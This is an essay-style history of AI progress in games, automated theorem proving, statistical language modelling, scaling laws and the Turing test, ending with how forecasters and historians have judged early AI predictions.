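After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. Go positions are also hard to score, because the stones are all alike and a programmer cannot just add up their values. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might take a hundred years or more to beat people at Go.

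It took nineteen years. The first large step, in 2006, was Monte Carlo tree search, which removed the need for a formula to judge positions, something nobody had managed to write. To judge a position, the program plays many partly random games from there to the end, counts how many each side wins, and spends more time on the moves that do well.

Then DeepMind trained neural networks, descendants of McCulloch and Pitts's nets, to suggest promising moves and estimate who was winning. Its program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5-0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4-1 in 2016. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. But computing power explains only about half of the variation in strength among Go programs, and new methods such as DeepMind's probably explain much of the rest.

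DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 from the rules and games against itself. It beat a version of the chess engine Stockfish while examining only about a thousandth as many positions per second. Unlike Samuel's checkers program, which was given a list of features, AlphaZero had to find its own. Stockfish has used a neural network to score positions since 2020.

### Learning from dead ends

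For logic, the largest gain after the 1960s came from better search. A satisfiability solver looks for a way to make a propositional formula true, a problem Cook had proved to be among the hardest of its type. The basic method, from the early 1960s, is to guess that one letter is true, work out what follows, guess another, and go back after a contradiction.

Suppose the formula includes these two lines:

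1. not A, or not B, or C
2. not A, or not B, or not C

The solver guesses that A is true, then guesses the values of twenty unrelated letters, then guesses that B is true. Line 1 now requires C to be true, and line 2 requires it to be false. A simple solver makes B false and continues. Whenever it later has to change one of the twenty other letters, it may try B again and reach the same contradiction, up to 2²⁰ (more than a million) times.

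In 1996 João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah published a solver that finds the cause of each failed attempt and adds a line to rule it out. Here the cause is that A and B are both true, so the solver adds a third line, "not A, or not B". From then on it makes B false as soon as A is true, whatever the other letters are. Applying Robinson's resolution rule to lines 1 and 2 gives the same line. Earlier provers applied that rule to everything and produced too many useless lines, but this solver adds only lines derived from its own failures, which are relevant to its current search. This technique, called clause learning, let engineers check circuit designs whose formulas have hundreds of thousands of letters or more.

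Clause learning does not make the worst cases of satisfiability fast to solve. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve these cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. This is a stronger claim than the belief that no fast method exists. If the disproof is right, the time grows more slowly than most computer scientists had assumed, though it could still grow far too fast for practical use. OpenAI published the model's output so that experts could start to work out what it means, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

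### The first two candidates for an important theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, after others had tried for more than a century. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, which a computer took over a thousand hours to check. The theorem was famous enough to suit Simon's forecast, but the computer did not discover it, since Appel and Haken devised the proof and used the computer for the part that was too long for people to do.

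The next candidate came from a program that searched for the proof itself. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three laws are enough to give all of Boolean algebra. If + means "or" and n means "not", two of the laws allow one to reorder and regroup sums. The third is

n(n(n(y) + x) + n(x + y)) = x

A truth table with four rows shows that "or" and "not" obey this law. Neither Robbins nor the logician Alfred Tarski could prove the converse, that everything that obeys the three laws also obeys all the others. In the early 1980s Steve Winker showed that the converse would follow if there were always some x and y for which n(x + y) = n(x).

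William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave this task to his program EQP. EQP assumed that no such x and y exist and looked for a contradiction, as Robinson's method does. It found one on 10 October 1996, after about eight days on one processor with 30 megabytes of memory, according to McCune's *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*.

EQP needed a strong heuristic to prove the Robbins conjecture. When the order and grouping of a sum do not matter, two expressions can match in a huge number of ways. *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) gives the example of x + x + x and y + z + u + v, which match in 1,044,569 ways. McCune's heuristic kept only 139 of them, so the program could in principle miss a proof, though nobody had seen this happen.

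Hurd describes the result as the first time a computer found a checkable proof of a theorem that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. People had narrowed the question, but nobody had told the program how to answer it. The theorem's importance is debatable. *breakthrough in AI*, a mailing-list post from 1996, pointed out that able mathematicians had worked on the problem, but placed it on the fringe between mathematics and logic. If the theorem counts as important, the delay in the table falls from 59 years to 29.

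EQP improved on the provers of the 1960s and ran on a faster machine, so its success is another case of diminishing returns. That success did not lead to a run of similar discoveries. Such programs need a problem that someone has already stated in a few short formulas, and most of mathematics is hard to put in that form.

### Language models and Lean

The automated mathematics of 2025 and 2026 came from language models, which learn to continue text and can write proofs in ordinary mathematical English. In July 2025 OpenAI reported that one of its models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A participant in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2025) noted that the model used no tools and had about as much time as the students. Olympiad problems, unlike open research problems, have known answers. Three months later, an OpenAI manager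 announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems collected from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported that the model had found solutions other people had already published.

A language model's proof can look convincing and still be wrong. To catch errors, someone, or the model itself, can rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so exactly that a fairly small program can check every step by rule. Even if the model makes thousands of bad guesses, Lean rejects any step that does not follow. Newell and Simon's approach also combined fallible guesses with exact checking, but their heuristics came from a short list they had written themselves, whereas a language model draws its guesses from an enormous amount of mathematical text.

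In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then reported ten more results. In September the company published a solution to a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model worked for 88 hours, and translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17.

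The Navier-Stokes proof also showed that a check in Lean does not establish that the code matches the published paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two did not correspond. Hansen thought the code probably did contain a correct solution, but a different one from the paper's, Hindustan Times reported.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Independent checking had covered only a small part of them by late November:

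- About 42 per cent of the main results had a proof in Lean, and OpenAI itself called the manuscripts raw research data, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported.
- OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others.
- Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his own field, number theory. He thought seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).
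- Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors that might be serious.

Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group of results answers one problem, the release covers about 9 per cent of those tried, and OpenAI chose which results were worth publishing. Without the failures, outsiders cannot tell whether the model solved a representative sample of open problems or the easiest ones. Scientific American described an earlier result by OpenAI's model Astra whose key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. The magazine attributed this and several other recent results to superhuman patience in assembling known pieces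 rather than to a profound leap. On that account, mathematics contained many relatively easy problems that people had never had time to solve.

### The Riemann hypothesis

That explanation is harder to apply to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If so, mathematicians have the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Armstrong and colleagues had used the hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict.

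Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, and Claude then supplied key steps that he admits he does not yet fully understand. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics in Lean.) Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Two tools also confirmed that its final theorem is exactly the version of the hypothesis that experts had vetted for Mathlib. This addresses the main remaining worry, that a program may have proved something slightly different from what people meant. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證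 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) noted that the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, because its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance.

This is the strongest candidate for fulfilling Simon's forecast, since nobody disputes the theorem's importance. But a person chose the approach, so someone who reads "a computer will discover and prove" strictly may prefer the disproof of Erdős's conjecture six months earlier, which OpenAI describes as AI-generated. Either way, the forecast was fulfilled in 2026. Mathematicians are also reading a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If it is correct, people could solve the problem without AI at about the same time.

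Expert forecasts had by then become too cautious. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. In March he had said that people prize such problems partly because solving them would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains either.

### Dreyfus's complex formal tasks

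Dreyfus wrongly expected digital computers to have little success in his Area IV, which included chess, Go and proofs in undecidable mathematics. Computers now beat every human player at both games and prove theorems that had defeated generations of mathematicians. Turing's limit still holds, but it did not prevent these successes.

Dreyfus was wrong about chess and Go in different ways. He thought "counting out" possibilities was inadequate for chess, but after thirty more years of faster machines and better programs it was enough to beat the world's best player. Papert had been right to treat the gap between checkers and chess as one of degree. In Go, counting out with handwritten rules failed for decades. Progress came when programs learned to pick out promising moves before examining them, which looks much like the "zeroing in" that Dreyfus thought only people could do. He had identified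 a real weakness in the programs of 1965 but mistook it for a limit of digital computers.

### Whether success in chess carried over

Shannon hoped in 1950 that chess would lead to progress on translation and other more important problems. Deep Blue did not lead to such progress, because its special processors and scoring formula were useful only for chess.

Learned evaluation worked across more games. The same AlphaZero method mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, given only the rules of each. All three have exact rules and a clear result, so a program can play itself millions of times and know at the end of every game how well it did. A program can't practise translation this way, because no rule decides whether one sentence is a good translation of another. Success therefore spread within Area IV, but understanding language, in Area II, needed a different source of training.

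The mathematical systems of 2026 began as language models that could already write prose and computer programs, and researchers then trained them to do mathematics, rather than starting with theorem provers and extending them to other subjects. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies are investing in mathematics because they see combining machine learning with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. An article in *Understanding AI* raises the opposite possibility, that a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof checker Lean can determine immediately, and with near certainty, whether a proof is valid, but nobody has a comparable checker for wedding plans.

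## What became of the statistical study of language, 1971-2026

A program that predicts text can check each prediction against the text that follows, so it needs no outside checker like Lean. Shannon used this comparison in 1951 to measure how well people guess English, and language models learn from it today. In the years between, a group of engineers at IBM treated speech, and then translation, as problems of communication.

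### Speech as a message on a noisy line

In 1971 an IBM task force recommended research on speech recognition. According to Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, the company worried that customers would soon have all the computing power they needed, and speech recognition was likely to require much more. Frederick Jelinek took charge of the group in 1972. He had trained in information theory at MIT, where he also sat in on Chomsky's lectures and considered switching to linguistics until his thesis adviser objected.

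In the group's noisy-channel model, a speaker sends a message W, a string of words. The voice and the microphone turn it into a sound signal A, much as a bad telephone line garbles a message. The recogniser has only A, and looks for the words that make

P(A | W) × P(W)

as large as possible. P(A | W) is the probability that someone saying W would produce the sound A, and P(W) is the probability that anyone would say W in the first place. "A grey tape" and "a great ape" sound almost alike, so P(A | W) hardly separates them and P(W) has to decide. The group called its estimate of P(W) a language model, and the name stuck.

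At first the engineers made up a small grammar and had people read out sentences it generated, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol". They measured the task's difficulty by its perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the entropy. Their grammar had a perplexity of about 7, so each word was roughly as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely ones. ARPA, the American defence research agency, had started a parallel project in 1971, with Allen Newell as one of the main people behind it. Its test sentences had a perplexity of about 2, and most of its teams used templates and handwritten rules. Jelinek thought the project's best recogniser was the one that used statistics, though he was not a neutral judge.

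Around 1978 the group moved on to real office correspondence with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. A linguist offered to "just make a little grammar" for it, but never did. The engineers counted three-word sequences instead, one word more than Shannon had managed by hand. There are 125 billion possible triples of 5,000 words, and most of them never turned up in the text the group had. A probability of zero would make the recogniser reject a perfectly good phrase, so the engineers mixed the frequency of the triple with those of the pair and the single word. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a word has a frequency of 0 after the last two words, 0.02 after the last one, and 0.001 overall. Its probability is then

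0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0061

By 1984 the resulting system, Tangora, could transcribe speech in nearly real time if speakers paused between words and had first trained it on their own voices. The engineers were still sure that a proper grammar would beat their crude counts. They commissioned a large collection of parsed sentences so they could learn a grammar from it, but found that adding parts of speech to the language model did not help.

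### Weaver's idea with more text

In 1987 the group applied the same formula to translation. It treated a French sentence F as an English sentence E that had passed through a noisy channel, which is close to Weaver's suggestion that a foreign text is English in code. An anonymous reviewer rejected the group's first results in 1988, writing that everyone had recognised the approach as mistaken by 1950 and that "the crude force of computers is not science". In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), Brown, Cocke and colleagues credited Weaver and blamed the long neglect of his idea on weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text.

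Unlike the codebreaker in Weaver's story, who had only the coded text, the IBM group had the same text in two languages, because Canadian law requires the proceedings of parliament to appear in English and French. The group extracted about three million pairs of sentences from these proceedings.

The pairs did not show which word matched which, so the program had to work that out. A simplified case has two pairs, "the house" with *la maison* and "the flower" with *la fleur*. Each of the three French words starts with a probability of 1/3 of being the translation of "the". But *la* appears in both pairs, and the other two words appear in only one each. When the program divides the credit among the possible matches and recalculates, the probability of *la* rises to 1/2. This makes *maison* a better match for "house", and after another round *la* reaches 3/5. Brown and colleagues ran a fuller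 version on 40,000 sentence pairs, and it found without a dictionary that "the" most often becomes *le* or *la*.

It also found that "hear" becomes *bravo* with a probability of 0.992. English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!", and the program had learned that one "hear" usually produces the *bravo* and the other produces nothing. To translate *bravo* into English, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate:

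P(E | F) = P(E) × P(F | E) ÷ P(F)

P(F) is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it when it looks for the best one. In the next table, IBM's measured word probabilities give the 0.48 and the 0.41, and the other inputs are invented:

| English candidate E | P(E) | P(*bravo* given E) | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hear, hear | 0.002 | 0.48 | 0.00096 | 91% |
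| Bravo | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.00009 | 8.5% |
| Hear | 0.00001 | 0.41 | 0.000004 | 0.4% |

"Bravo" is the best match for the French word on its own, but the language model makes another translation more probable because members of parliament rarely say "bravo" in English. That translation is right for parliament, but the same probabilities would produce absurd translations in a book about deafness.

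The IBM group tested the method on 73 new French sentences, with a vocabulary of 1,000 English words. The researchers marked the results themselves and counted 48 per cent as reasonable translations, although only 5 per cent matched the official version exactly and 37 per cent were ungrammatical. Correcting the output took about 60 per cent fewer keystrokes than typing the translations from scratch. The group had used only about one per cent of its translated text, so there was obvious room to improve. *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993) further developed the method for matching words. Google adopted statistical translation in the 2000s and began replacing it with neural networks in 2016.

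### Training a network to predict

A table of counts treats every word as unrelated to every other. Having "the nurse sneezed" in the table has no effect on the probability of "the doctor sneezed". Models that group words into classes avoid part of the problem. In 2000 Fernando Pereira trained one on newspaper text, and it gave Chomsky's sentence about colourless green ideas roughly 200,000 times the probability of the same words in reverse.

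In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal published a neural network that represents each word as a list of numbers and adjusts these lists as it learns to predict the next word. Words that people use in similar ways end up with similar numbers, so what the network learns about "nurse" also affects its predictions about "doctor". Most language models since 2017 have used a network called the transformer, which can draw directly on any earlier word in a passage of many thousands of words when making a prediction.

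Training repeats the same few steps:

1. The network reads part of a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one.
2. The program looks up the actual next token and computes the cost, −log₂ of the probability the network gave it.
3. It calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would alter this cost, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

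Suppose the text continues "The fuse has" with "blown". If the network gave "blown" a probability of 0.25, the cost is 2 bits. At 0.5 it would be 1 bit, and at 0.01 about 6.6 bits. The average cost over a whole text is the cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −(1/n) Σ log₂ q(next token | earlier tokens)

where n is the number of tokens and q is the network's probability. Cross-entropy can never, on average, fall below the entropy of the source. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss, but a model that takes it for a fair coin needs 1 bit. The extra 0.53 bits measure how wrong the model is.

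### Prediction as compression

Shannon had already turned prediction into compression with his reduced text, which replaced each letter that a reader guessed correctly with a dash. Arithmetic coding, a modern method, does this with probabilities. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next words in proportion to their predicted probabilities. The sender keeps only the part belonging to the actual word, then divides that part in the same way for the next word. After three words with probabilities of ½, ¼ and ½, the remaining interval is 1/16 wide, and it takes about −log₂(1/16) = 4 binary digits to name a number inside it. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the words.

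Better predictions therefore produce a shorter code. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) conclude that training a language model in the usual way trains it to compress as much as possible. In their test on a billion bytes of Wikipedia, the common program gzip reduced the file to 32.3 per cent of its size, and the language model Llama 2, with seven billion weights, reduced it to 8.9 per cent.

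Since a byte is eight bits, 8.9 per cent is about 0.7 bits per character, within the range of 0.6 to 1.3 that Shannon had measured for a human reader. The comparison is rough because the Wikipedia file contains repetitive formatting codes, and Llama 2's training data may have included many of the same articles. Decompressing the file also requires the model, which takes up 14 times as much space as the original file.

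The same researchers tried the models on data other than text. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text, compressed patches of grey photographs to 43.4 per cent of their size and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent. The image format PNG compressed the patches to 58.5 per cent, and the audio format FLAC compressed the speech to 30.3 per cent. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the images. Training a large model on varied text had given it some ability to find patterns in unfamiliar data, though predicting the brightness of the next pixel is still far from knowing what a photograph shows.

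Some researchers have proposed compression as a test of intelligence. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the proposal to Matthew Mahoney in 1999 and to the Hutter Prize of 2006, which rewards better compression of Wikipedia. If these researchers are right, Shannon's measure also measures progress towards general intelligence. But saving one bit improves a compressor's score by the same amount whether it comes from predicting a comma or the answer to a hard question, so the average can hide most of what people care about.

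### What more computing buys

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the cross-entropy of language models falls as a power of the computing used in training. Their exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the computing multiplies the cross-entropy by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. Halving it would take about a million (2²⁰) times the computing.

Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more detailed formula:

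L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the cross-entropy per token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part that no amount of either removes, which makes it an estimate of the entropy of the text itself. Their fitted values were α = 0.34, β = 0.28, A = 406.4, B = 410.7 and E = 1.69, in a unit equal to 1.44 bits. Computing grows with N × D, so ten times as many weights and ten times as much text take about a hundred times the computing. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the formula gives:

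| Weights | Training tokens | Computing | Cross-entropy, bits per token | Bits above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 2.79 | 0.36 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 2.62 | 0.18 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 2.53 | 0.09 |

Each hundredfold increase halves the loss above the floor, E. The floor is uncertain, and in 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the data and put it at 1.82. Nobody has tested the formula at the sizes in the last row.

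A small fall in cross-entropy can still produce a large gain on a task. A model that gets each step of a 30-step task right 90 per cent of the time completes the whole task in 4 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent per step the figure is 21 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 74 per cent. The combinatorial explosion follows the same exponential arithmetic, but here the arithmetic magnifies small improvements in the model. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many reports of sudden new abilities came from all-or-nothing scoring, which counts only complete successes.

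Recent findings support the basic pattern but complicate its use. *Know Your Limits* (2025) describes large language models as by far the most effective compressors of language, and treats it as unsurprising that bigger models trained on more text compress better. It also looks for designs that could reach the same compression with less training, which would shift the curve. Since about 2024, developers have improved their models partly by rewarding correct answers and by letting models work longer on each problem. Cross-entropy on ordinary text does not measure those gains, so the formula is no longer a good guide to what the next model can do.

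### The outcome of Turing's forecast

In 1950 Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer would fool at least 30 per cent of average interrogators in a five-minute conversation. From the 1990s the Loebner Prize, an annual contest, offered a grand prize for a program that robustly passed such a test. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) notes that nobody had won the grand prize when the contest ended in 2020. In 2014 a program posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled ten of thirty judges, but the pose excused its poor English and the sample was tiny.

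Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a much better test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), first released in 2025. Interrogators exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, then had to pick the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games played by 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Some models received only minimal instructions, while others were also told to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers also tested ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for comparison.

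| System | Students who took it for the person | Online participants who did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with the persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1, with the persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1, minimal instructions | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 17% | 25% |

Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late. With the persona, both models easily passed his 30 per cent mark, and interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the person more often than they picked the real person. In a repeat with fifteen-minute conversations, they picked GPT-5 59 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 56 per cent of the time.

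The result also shows how little it took to meet the forecast. ELIZA, which works by matching patterns, came within three points of Turing's figure among the online participants. Some people judged it human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an artificial intelligence. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He added that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so, since they did much worse without the persona.

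Turing had also guessed that 10⁹ binary digits of storage would be enough. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights of 16 binary digits each, or about 6.5 × 10¹² digits in total. That is about 6,500 times his guess and within the range he quoted for the human brain, though a smaller model might pass too. He was closer about the method. Most of what filled the store was learned, as in the child-machine he preferred, rather than written by hand by sixty programmers over fifty years.

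### Longer tasks and unfamiliar games

Models can also be tested on abilities other than conversation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by the time the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

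This is much faster growth than the scaling formulas give for cross-entropy, but it covers a narrower range of work than the hours suggest. Most of the tasks involve software and have results that a program can score. An employer also could not trust a model that succeeds half the time to do a day's work unsupervised.

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out the rules and goal of small games without instructions. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what information is available to the model, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC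 Prize Foundation, September 2026). The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The 37-point gap comes from the harnesses, so each score measures the model and its harness together.

### How much information theory contributed

Brown and colleagues thought that Weaver's approach had been sound and had lacked only computers and text. One can extend their explanation to the whole history. Shannon had the right objective in 1948, but counting by hand limited him to word pairs. Once computers did the work, the results kept improving. The speech researcher Hermann Ney took a similar view in a lecture four years before the transformer (Ney 2013), listing neural networks as just one of many improvements to statistical methods over forty years.

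The opposing explanation is that the advance came from neural networks and owed little to the work of the 1950s. A good test is a case where researchers had the text and the computers but still used tables of word counts. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google counted sequences of up to five words in two trillion words of text, more than Chinchilla later trained on. The tables improved Google's translations, and adding more text improved them further. But a five-word table predicts each word from only the previous four, and text generated from one becomes incoherent within a sentence or two. Extending the table to twenty words would not help much, because nearly every twenty-word sequence is new.

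Shannon's tables therefore did reach something like a discontinuity, and getting past it took a different kind of model rather than more computing. His objective has not reached one so far, since the quantity he estimated from people's guesses still guides the training of the largest networks. Anyone who extrapolated from his samples in 1950 would have been right about what to optimise but would have wrongly expected counting to be enough.

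McCulloch and Pitts's nets were one of the early successes, so it would also be odd to credit neural networks instead of those successes. Training nets with many layers, though, required a new idea as well as a faster machine.

### The first-step argument and everyday language

In 2012 Dreyfus used the first-step argument against people who expected machines to surpass humanity soon. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made the case against more recent systems, pointing out that people had hailed Deep Blue, IBM's quiz program Watson and the language model GPT-3 each as a step towards general intelligence. She called it a fallacy to assume that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (*For Yann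 Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, Alliancy, September 2026).

The reasoning is as sound as it was in the 1960s, but the systems are different. The Logic Theorist and Samuel's program each did one thing, and GPS needed a person to put every puzzle into symbols first. A single language model translates, writes programs, proves theorems and takes instructions in ordinary English. Mitchell's term "narrow" no longer describes it well. Its successes are also better evidence than the early ones were, because the sceptics had said the methods would fail on everyday language.

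None of this shows that general intelligence is close. A critic can reply that programs get easy feedback on text, software and games, but not on much of life. Testing that objection would require measures of performance on long tasks with no automatic score, and these hardly exist yet. The first-step argument is therefore still a reason not to predict a date for general intelligence with confidence, but it no longer gives much reason to expect that progress will stop at a particular point.

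In 1965 Dreyfus listed understanding a language among the tasks that a digital computer could not do. Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen is a poor test of this today, because it is famous and language models' training data includes discussions of it. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a better test, with questions such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer, so answering correctly requires some knowledge of sizes. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reported a model that answered 90 per cent of the original questions correctly. On a larger set, from which they had removed many accidental clues, the best model scored 79 per cent and people scored 94. OpenAI reported 87.5 per cent for GPT-4 on that set in 2023.

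Dreyfus was therefore wrong about what digital computers can do. He had a stronger case against writing the rules of everyday language by hand, which nobody has managed. By 1992 he saw neural networks as the alternative, but he doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared their needs and emotions and had something like a human body. Language models have none of these, yet they generalise well enough to pass for a person in conversation. They did, however, learn from an enormous amount of text written by people with needs, emotions and bodies.

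## How forecasting researchers and historians have judged the expectations

Machines eventually passed Turing's test, beat the best chess players and proved important new theorems, but between 25 and 59 years later than forecast. Knowing this makes it harder to judge whether the forecasters were unreasonable or only wrong. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was inevitable and that those involved should have foreseen it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Armstrong and colleagues add that people misremember their failed predictions as correct. For these reasons, Armstrong and colleagues judge a forecast only by its original wording and by what people knew at the time.

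A reasonable forecast can fail. If someone gives each of ten events a 20 per cent chance and only two happen, the forecaster made no mistake about the other eight. Simon gave no probabilities with his 1957 forecasts, so a reader has to guess how confident he was before asking whether his evidence justified that confidence.

### The case for the Dartmouth group

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the Dartmouth proposers relied on an outside view, which means judging a project by how similar projects have turned out, and not by its own details. They reconstruct the reasoning roughly like this:

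1. The proposers had often taken a complex problem, built a simple model of it, and then made the model more complicated.
2. These models had produced useful insights or working machines.
3. Language, abstraction and creativity looked like problems of the same kind.
4. The same approach would therefore probably work on them.

They admit that this reconstruction is partly subjective and do not claim that the four men consciously reasoned this way. The proposal does not contain such an argument either.

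The third step seemed more plausible in 1955 than it does now. Computers were already doing long calculations that only highly skilled people could do, and nobody had yet noticed what researchers now call Moravec's paradox, that abstract reasoning often needs little computation while seeing and moving need a great deal. Most children can follow a story about a toy box years before they can prove a theorem, so anyone who judged a task's difficulty by how hard people find it would have expected a machine that proved theorems to follow the story easily.

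Armstrong and colleagues think that some evidence against the proposers' confidence was available at the time. Philosophers had long pointed out how complicated the mind is. The successes of formal models might have come from the easiest problems. The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected such a machine to be intelligent had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted.

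The memory figure is the easiest of these to check. Even Turing's guess at the storage needed for the imitation game was about 13,600 times the 701's memory. But the proposers had acknowledged that existing machines might be too small. So their more questionable claim was that the main obstacle was a lack of good programs.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the proposal would have been close to ideal if it had expressed more uncertainty about which parts would be hard. They think that nobody in 1955 had good reason to call the tasks unfeasible, and that plausible predictions have rarely turned out so wrong.

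Part of this verdict depends on reading the proposal as predicting that every problem on its list would be easy, although its only claim with a deadline was much smaller. Armstrong and colleagues also wrote in 2014 that nobody had completed any of the tasks, a claim that is much harder to defend now that programs use language well.

They think the Dartmouth group understood certain concepts informally, captured some of that understanding in a formal model, and wrongly inferred that a formal model could capture all of it. This main lesson has held up better for models written by hand than for language models. Nobody has managed to write out such a model of English by hand. But a language model is also a formal model, because it assigns exact probabilities to words, and it captures far more of the language than anyone has written down as rules.

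### Which past cases to compare with

Armstrong and colleagues find that Dreyfus's 1965 report also used the outside view. Dreyfus expected the field's pattern of early success followed by disappointment to continue. The same method therefore led to opposite forecasts, depending on which past cases the forecaster considered similar.

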